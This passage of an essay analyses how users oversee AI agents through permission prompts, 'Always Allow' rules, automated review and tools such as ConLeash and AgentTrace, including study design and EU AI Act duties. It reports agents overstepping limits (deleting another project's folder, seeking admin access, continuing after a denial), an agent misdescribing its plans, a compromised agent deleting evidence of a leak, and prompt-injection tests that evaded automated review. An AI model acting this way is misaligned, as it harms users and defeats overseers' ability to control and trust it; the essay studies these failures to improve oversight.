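(54 − 4)² / (54 + 4) = 43.1

A value above 3.84 is significant at the usual 5% level. In Anthropic's experiment, automated review alone blocked 800 commands and the tester alone blocked 6. The same test gives a value of 782 for these counts.

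However, a gap of zero would not mean that users had judged their own knowledge accurately. If 29 people were overconfident and 29 were underconfident, the gap would be zero and the test would find no difference, although 58 people had misjudged what they knew. Researchers should therefore publish all four cells.

Scoring also affects both totals. Counting a middling rating as a claim to understand will widen the gap. Guessing will narrow it, because about half of the users who don't know the answer to a true-or-false question will guess correctly. If users had to get four such questions right, about 1 guesser in 16 would pass. Yan publicly registered the planned analysis before collecting the main data, and registering these cut-offs in the same way would stop researchers from choosing the ones that give the most striking gap.

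### How many people

For a single percentage, the number of people needed for a 95% margin of error *m* is

*n* = 1.96² × *p*(1 − *p*) / *m*²

The required sample is largest when *p* = 0.5. A margin of error of 10 points then requires 3.84 × 0.25 / 0.01 = 96 people, six times as many as took part in the ConLeash study. Halving the margin to 5 points quadruples the sample to 384.

The gap is the difference between two answers from each person. In the invented example, its margin of error is about 11 points, so the true gap could plausibly be anywhere from 39 to 61 points. Reducing the margin to 10 points would take about 127 people. Comparing two separate groups takes more people because both percentages are uncertain, and a 10-point margin on the difference can require 192 people in each group.

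One way to arrange the sample is in four groups of 192:

| Group | Questions about harm beforehand | Pauses | Overreach in the session |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | No | Yes |
| 2 | Yes | No | Yes |
| 3 | No | Yes | Yes |
| 4 (half learn the outcome at the end) | No | No | No |

This comes to 768 people. At the €9 an hour that Li, Dai and colleagues paid, a 40-minute session costs €6 a person, or about €4,600 in total before the recruitment company's fees. Each person does only some of the parts, which keeps the sessions short. HAT-Lab's designers similarly gave each participant three of the nine tasks, because all nine would have taken more than two hours.

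It would be a mistake to save money by planting ten dangerous actions in each session and recruiting a tenth as many people. Ten decisions by one careless user aren't independent evidence, and overreach by the agent would no longer be rare.

### Questions about harm make people more watchful

The hardest problem is that asking users to list what could go wrong with "Always Allow" may lead them to decline it. The researchers would then have measured the foresight of people they had prompted to think ahead, and ordinary users get no such prompt.

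Earlier studies had this problem but did not measure it. Wu and colleagues deliberately began by asking participants how important privacy was to them and what worried them about it. Yan asked about preferences before the task, and the Pochampally team asked about concerns. Every participant was asked these questions, so there is no group without them for comparison.

Comparing groups 1 and 2 would measure the effect of answering the questions, and the harmless twins would show whether users had become better at recognising overreach or only readier to refuse. Suppose, again with invented figures, that users who hadn't answered the questions blocked 20% of overreach and 4% of the harmless twins, and users who had answered them blocked 40% and 12%. The questions would have doubled the amount of overreach blocked. But *d′*, which measures how well people tell overreach from the harmless twins,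 would be about 0.9 in both groups, so the questions would have made users readier to refuse without making them better at recognising what to refuse.

This remedy requires an extra group, and it corrects only the average. Group 1 behaves naturally but has made no forecasts, and making forecasts may change how group 2 behaves.

Researchers could hide the purpose instead, by asking users to list everything they expect the agent to do, good or bad. This gives less of a hint about harms, but people will list fewer of them, and may leave one out only because they thought of the benefits first. Asking a week earlier, in what looks like an unrelated survey, gives the hint time to fade. But some people won't come back for the second part, and those who do may have read or heard something about agents in between.

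Researchers could also ask immediately after the click and before the agent acts, when the question can no longer influence the decision. But people who have just clicked "Always Allow" have a reason to play down the dangers, and the question may affect every later decision in the session. Only the first decision is certain to be unaffected by the questions, so each person supplies one uncontaminated pair of decision and answer.

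The last option is to ask about standing permissions that people granted long before the study. According to Anthropic, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a standing permission for shell commands by June 2026. Many of these rules let the agent run any program in a language such as Python, so in practice it can do almost anything a shell command could. Researchers could show users their own rule, ask whether they understand it, and then ask what it allows the agent to do. This resembles asking phone users about recorded moments from their own week. The questions can't have influenced the decision, since it was made months earlier. But researchers can't tell from the answers what users foresaw at the time, because someone who knows today what the rule allows may have found out only after writing it.

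## What the awareness gap implies for the design of oversight

A user who approves a harmful action may not have read the prompt, may have misjudged the consequences, may have had no easy way to check them, or may have understood the risk and accepted it. A log records the same click in all four cases, but each needs a different remedy. A more prominent warning might help a user who didn't read the prompt, but it would do little for one who read it and believed that "Always Allow" covered only one folder.

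### Permissions that reach further than users think

Designers can correct that belief by explaining the permission better, or they can shrink the permission until the belief is true. ConLeash takes the second approach. It describes every tool call by four properties: the source of the data, its destination, its sensitivity, and the call's effects, such as reading, writing or deleting. An "Always Allow" then sets a limit on each. If φ is a new call, φ′ is a permission the user has already granted, and ⊑ means "lies within", the call runs without a prompt only when φ ⊑ φ′, which requires all four of these:

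source ⊑ source′, destination ⊑ destination′, sensitivity ⊑ sensitivity′, effects ⊑ effects′

A file lies within its folder, for example, and the folder lies within the computer. Reading lies within "reading and writing", but deleting doesn't.

Suppose a customer has asked about prices, and the agent wants to search the folder `/project/sales/` for them. ConLeash offers to allow this for one file or for the whole folder, and the user chooses "Always Allow" for the folder. The permission now lets the agent read ordinary files in that folder into its own working context. These are some things the agent might try next:

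| Next action | What exceeds the permission | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Search another price list in the folder | Nothing | Runs |
| Search the whole home directory | Source | Prompts |
| Read a file of access keys in the folder | Sensitivity | Prompts |
| Delete an old price list | Effect | Prompts |
| Upload a price list to a public website | Destination and effect | Prompts |

At each prompt the user can refuse, allow the action once, or widen the permission.

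Users can also write prohibitions that later approvals can't override, such as never sending files from outside the project to external recipients. ConLeash tracks sensitive data from one step to the next, so this rule still holds if the agent finds a private file, compresses it and tries to email the archive. In tests on ConsentBench, ConLeash caught 341 of 356 steps that broke a prohibition. It missed some because its rule language is limited. For instance, it couldn't enforce "never add external attendees to calendar events" because it had no way to tell a company's own email addresses from outside ones.

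The safeguard depends on correct labels. A language model assigns the four properties to each call, and an ordinary program then compares them with the user's permissions. The program always gives the same answer for the same labels, but if the model labels a file of access keys as ordinary, the program will let the agent read it. Labelling is also slow. Li and colleagues emphasise that the comparison takes 8.2 milliseconds, but the labelling before it takes 4.69 seconds per call, which would add almost four minutes to a session of 50 calls. They expect labelling calls in advance and storing the results to remove most of this delay.

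In the user study, participants chose "Always Allow" in 46.3% of decisions with ConLeash and 13.3% with ordinary prompts. With ConLeash, 41.9% of tool calls ran without a prompt because they fell within a permission the user had already granted. People may reasonably have been more willing to grant standing permissions because they could see the limits. But ConLeash also displayed several versions of "Always Allow" where the ordinary prompt had one, so even people who clicked at random would have chosen it more often. Nobody asked participants what the permissions they had chosen would cover.

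A narrower permission gives users another chance to review what the agent is doing, but doesn't ensure that they take it. In Yan's study, people approved two thirds of the overreach that their own "ask" rules brought to them for approval. A ConLeash user who behaved like this would keep widening the permission when prompted, and could end up with something close to the original "Always Allow".

Refusals have a scope too, and most prompts leave it unclear. "Deny" may mean "not this command" or "don't do this at all". The practitioner whose Codex agent stopped asking and kept working probably meant the broader refusal, but the agent may have acted on the narrower one. *Let the Agent Do It?* recommends that tools let users distinguish between rejecting one action and ruling out a whole approach.

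### Describing consequences in plain words

People also misjudge single actions, and a clearer description of the action may help. A reader learns more from "Send the quarterly report to someone outside your company" than from the name of an email tool.

Designers also have to decide where in a permission request to put the most important information. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, 107 practitioners answered questions about permissions and could choose several answers. Of these, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them, 31.8% check the named file, 25.2% focus on the command or title, and 20.6% approve by default. Some of these users won't see a recipient's address if it is in the third line, so it should go in the title.

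The application should write its description of an action from the tool call, because an agent's account of its plans can differ from what it does. One practitioner approved an action expecting one thing, and the agent did another. Even an accurate description may leave out the consequence that matters. A user can understand "Post publicly that you are travelling" and still not think of burglars. The approval prompt could mention them, but listing every possible harm would make it too long to read. The best harms to include are probably serious ones that users often fail to name when researchers ask them what could go wrong.

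There is little evidence that descriptions help. Neither Li and colleagues nor Yan tested whether people understood plain wording better than technical wording. On Android phones, people refused about half as many requests when the app gave an explanation. The explanations may have informed people or merely persuaded them, and a company that measured success by approvals would count either as a success.

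### Prompts that nobody reads

If users approve prompts without reading them, better wording can't help. This is the main argument for asking them less often and leaving routine decisions to automated review. On 14 August 2026, Anthropic made automated review the default for new Claude Code sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans. In October it announced the same change for most Claude apps.

Anthropic cited its tester experiment and its analysis of flagged sessions from real use. In the flagged sessions, serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared more than twice as often with manual approval. A model graded the harm in these sessions from 0 to 10, and "serious" meant 7 or above. A 7 was harm such as deleting rows from a company's live database, and a 10 was harm such as leaking its entire source code. The gap persisted at every level of severity that Anthropic tested.

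But users chose their own mode, so the comparison is better evidence that manual approval lets harm through than that automated review would have prevented it.

A test that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs can't show how much automated review contributes, because the models resisted almost all of the attacks without it. Trajectory Labs ran 72 scenarios containing malicious content designed to take over the agent, ten times each. With automated review, none of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models. Without it, only 0.09% succeeded against Anthropic's latest models, which would be two attempts out of 2,160 if these were the same three models.

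Apollo Research's attacks were harder to catch. Automated review missed 12% of them before Anthropic strengthened it and 7% afterwards. Apollo had shared some of these attacks with Anthropic beforehand, but the strengthened review also caught about half of the unshared attacks that the earlier version had missed.

Moving routine decisions to a model could also make the remaining prompts easier to take seriously. Suppose an agent takes 1,000 actions, ten of them dangerous. In separate tests by Anthropic, automated review blocked 89% of dangerous commands and 0.4% of harmless actions. At those rates, it would stop about nine of the dangerous actions and four of the harmless ones. If it passed these 13 to the user, 69% of the prompts would be for dangerous actions, compared with 1% if the user had to approve everything. People looking for rare targets tend to report that nothing is there, so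 a user who knows that most prompts are serious should be readier to refuse. However, the remaining dangerous action would run without anybody seeing it.

Claude Code does only part of this. When automated review blocks an action, the agent usually looks for another route or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the application goes back to manual approval. By then the user may have lost track of what the agent is doing. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), an Anthropic article about customers, reports that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions than under the old default. Someone who returns after an hour to a prompt about a file they have never heard of needs a summary of the agent's work, or they will again be approving actions they don't understand.

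### Safe in general, but not what this user meant

An action can be harmless by most standards and still be something the user didn't want. Li and colleagues tested this by replaying the 50 recorded sessions from six developers. ConLeash flagged 278 of the 291 boundary crossings (95.5%), and Claude Code's automated review blocked 6 (2.1%). An ordinary "Always Allow" caught none. In one session, an agent working on one project deleted a folder belonging to another. Automated review allowed the deletion as a routine local file operation, but ConLeash flagged it because the user's permission covered only the first project.

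The comparison was bound to favour ConLeash. Li and colleagues labelled the crossings themselves, using ConLeash's own definition of a boundary, so the 95.5% mostly measures how consistently the software applies its creators' definition. They don't report asking the developers which of the 291 actions they would have refused. They also don't report how many of the other 1,144 calls ConLeash flagged. The 278 correct flags alone come to between five and six prompts per session, and if developers would have approved nearly all of those actions, the prompts would soon become routine. (The researchers themselves describe the two systems as complementary, since automated review isn't designed to track what a user has previously permitted.)

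Automated review takes some account of what the user asked for. In a case Anthropic describes, an employee requested read-only access to billing data, the agent tried to obtain a role with full administrative control, and automated review caught the mismatch. But users rarely state the limits of a request so clearly. A user who asks an agent to "clean up the old files" while looking at one project hasn't specified which project they mean, and may not realise that the agent can reach another.

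The two approaches could be combined. ConLeash would detect when an action left the permitted area, and automated review would assess from the conversation whether the user had probably intended that. The user would see a prompt only when their intent was unclear. This might have caught the deletion in the second project without interrupting the developer for every harmless action outside the permitted area, but nobody appears to have tested the combination on users.

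### When to interrupt

Some decisions should still go to the user, but alerts only partly help. In HAT-Lab, participants noticed something in a larger share of tasks when they had to dismiss alerts, but in most tasks they still reported nothing unusual. Frequent interruptions also defeat the purpose of having an agent. One practitioner in *Let the Agent Do It?* complained of having to click something every ten seconds.

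The timing of an interruption may matter as much as its wording. *Let the Agent Do It?* cites work by Zhou and colleagues, who treated confirmation as a scheduling problem and placed checkpoints partway through a task. Their 48 participants preferred this to confirming everything at the end. This preference isn't evidence that they caught more mistakes, but an early checkpoint also leaves less work to undo when a user does catch one.

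Vorwerck's interviews with customers suggest which actions people want to check themselves. An engineer at the self-driving technology company Nuro uses automated review for all his own coding but checks each code review that the agent writes for another team. A manager at the healthcare company Garner Health doesn't let automated review approve Slack messages or emails. An engineer at the payroll company Gusto goes back to checking every step when the agent can change live systems. These are satisfied customers in a promotional article, so their accounts don't show how common such habits are. Still, their concern about messages matches that of the students who objected when OpenClaw sent an email without showing it to them. A product could ask for approval by default before sending messages to other people or changing live systems, and let users turn these prompts off.

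### Predicting what the user would have said

Automated review applies much the same standard to everyone, whereas a system that learned from a user's own decisions could answer as that user would. Wu and colleagues built a model to do this for requests to share data. It predicts whether the user would share the data and gives a confidence level for each prediction. Its inputs are a description of the user (including age range and attitudes to privacy), the user's earlier decisions, and recommendations based on what people with similar histories chose.

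The model predicted 85.1% of decisions correctly. Its most confident predictions were 94.4% accurate but covered only 25.9% of requests. Accuracy depended heavily on how many of the user's earlier decisions the model had. With none, it was 66.9%, slightly worse than the 69.3% it would have reached by always predicting "share", since users agreed to share in 5,244 of the 7,563 decisions. With decisions from one to four earlier requests, accuracy rose to 77.7%.

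These figures cover only the easier decisions. Wu and colleagues tested the model on "always share" and "never share" answers, and left out those in which people asked to decide again next time. The excluded answers made up more than half of the total and concerned the decisions in which users most wanted a say.

Wrongly predicting approval also does more harm than wrongly predicting refusal. The application can check a predicted refusal with the user, which takes a few seconds, but after a wrongly predicted approval the data has already been shared. The model predicted "share" for 15.2% of the requests that users had said they would never allow, or about 350 of 2,319. Using the model only to refuse requests, or to decide which ones to put to the user, would avoid most of this harm but save fewer prompts.

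Even a model that predicted its user's choices perfectly would copy the user's misunderstandings. Participants who wrongly thought a task needed some piece of data agreed to share it 78% of the time. A model trained on those answers would learn to share it, and the researchers would score that prediction as correct. Learning from other people doesn't solve this, because many of them make the same mistake. Participants overshared the name of their Slack workspace in 88.9% of cases, so the choices of similar users would make sharing it look normal. Wu and colleagues also found that their model tended to follow recommendations based on other users' choices even when the recommendations were wrong.

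It is unclear how much this affected the published accuracy. Wu and colleagues write that most of their analysis covers only data the tasks needed. This restriction may also apply to the model's training. If so, the model learned from a cleaner record than it would have in a real product, where nobody removes the approvals users gave by mistake.

Prediction could also make an uninformed approval permanent. Someone who clicks "Allow" on ten prompts without reading them supplies ten examples of apparent consent. After training on these examples, the system stops showing the prompts, and the user loses the chance to notice the mistake. This is why *Let the Agent Do It?* warns against treating repeated approvals as stable preferences. A more careful design would occasionally follow an approval with a factual question, such as who will receive the file, and train only on decisions the user could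 explain. It would collect far fewer examples, but Wu and colleagues found that even a few decisions improve predictions considerably.

### Records and undo

Some users read the prompt, understand it, and still can't tell whether the action is a good idea. Checking a price comparison means repeating the search, and checking what an agent installed means knowing where to look. When checking beforehand takes a lot of work, the product can make mistakes easier to find and reverse afterwards.

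Practitioners already rely on being able to undo an agent's mistakes. One of them in *Let the Agent Do It?* keeps backups and uses Git, a program that stores earlier versions of files. In the survey, 69.2% were less likely to approve deletions than other requests. Moving files to a bin for 30 days is much less risky than erasing them, yet both may appear in a prompt as "delete". Stating in the prompt which one will happen would help users decide which requests need more attention.

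Undo cannot make a recipient unread an email or make a leaked access key secret again. Delaying the action sometimes helps, as when a mail program holds a message for a minute before sending it, but only if the user checks the message during that minute. Undo may also make people approve actions more freely, which would be reasonable for reversible actions but dangerous if they overestimated what they could reverse.

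Users also can't undo something they don't know about. The people Peng and Li interviewed wanted to find out afterwards what an agent had touched, changed or downloaded, and not depend only on warnings beforehand. Peng and Li designed AgentTrace, a prototype that shows the sequence of actions, the files and services involved, the history of permissions, what led to each action, and what remains after the task. One interviewee wanted to know what was still there, because an ordinary log of 200 past actions doesn't show whether a background program is still running.

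In a scenario-based evaluation, Peng and Li found signs that AgentTrace helped people reconstruct what an agent had done and spot risky operations. The evaluation does not show whether people would open it in everyday use. The researchers had shown interviewees mock-ups of such records and asked which were most useful, a question that tends to draw favourable answers. Most of the software practitioners surveyed for *Let the Agent Do It?* said they review an agent's changes and its logs or reasoning, and 52.3% said they check the result once the agent has finished. People with less technical knowledge may look only at the result, which can seem fine even when the agent has also changed a settings file elsewhere.

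Records would be more useful if the application showed them to users without waiting to be asked. After a week, it could report that the agent had used one "Always Allow" to send 14 emails, including three to people outside the company. A user who had expected the agent to email only the accountant would learn what the permission allowed, and could withdraw it immediately. The application would have to provide its own button for this because, according to Li and colleagues, the Model Context Protocol defines no way to revoke a permission.

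The application also has to keep the record where the agent can't change it. In HAT-Lab's email task, the compromised agent deleted the evidence of its leak, and a user would have had no reason to trust its account of what it had done.

### Risks that users accept

The imaginary designer who clicked "Always Allow" because nothing in her mailbox could hurt her has no awareness gap. More warnings would waste her time and make her less likely to read the next one. Many practitioners make similar judgements. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, 82.2% were more likely to grant a permission when the agent worked in a controlled or isolated environment, and three interviewees said they paid less attention there. Paying less attention is reasonable if the isolation prevents the harm in question. An agent confined to one folder can't delete files elsewhere, but it may still be able to send email.

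Acceptance also has to come from the person who would bear the harm. The designer's mailbox contains other people's messages, and an employee may not mind leaking a client list when it is the organisation that would lose the clients. In such cases, an organisation can reasonably set limits that individual users can't override.

Claude Code has limits of this kind. Its automated review never approves sending code or secrets to an outside destination. A user who wants to send them anyway has to leave automated review mode or run the command personally. This extra effort stops people from agreeing by reflex but leaves a determined user free to go ahead. Organisations can also add their own prohibitions.

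While automated review is on, it also ignores some standing permissions that users wrote themselves, such as one that lets the agent run any Python program. Many users may never have realised that such a rule allows almost anything, and ignoring it protects them from actions they didn't mean to allow. But it also overrides the informed choice of users who understood the rule. The rule looks the same in both cases, so it would help to ask users a single question when they create it, such as whether the agent could now delete files without asking.

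### What Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires

Article 14 of the EU AI Act will require providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Overseers must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, notice when it behaves unexpectedly, and interpret its output correctly. They must also be able to disregard, override or reverse the output, and to interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar. Summer Yue couldn't stop OpenClaw from her phone while it was deleting her email. Under the article, overseers should also remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output.

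Article 14 applies only to systems that the Act classifies as high-risk. These include AI systems in products that EU safety law already regulates, such as medical devices, and systems for uses that the Act lists, such as recruitment, credit scoring, education and border control. An agent that ranks job applicants, as in one of HAT-Lab's tasks, would normally count as high-risk, while one that emails a report to an accountant normally would not.

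Li and colleagues say oversight becomes mandatory in August 2026, but the EU has since postponed it. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amending law took effect on 27 July 2026. The duties now apply from 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Li and colleagues also mention fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, but these are for using AI in ways that the Act prohibits. Fines for breaking the rules on high-risk systems are up to €15 million or 3%.

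Article 14 concerns what a system's design enables overseers to do, but it doesn't prescribe a test of whether they understand what they approve. A provider could try to satisfy it with an "Allow" button, a stop button and a page of instructions. However, most of Anthropic's testers approved a dangerous command at a prompt where they could have refused. A provider would have better evidence that its prompts work if it planted harmful and harmless actions among them, counted how many of each overseers stopped, and asked overseers what they thought they were approving.
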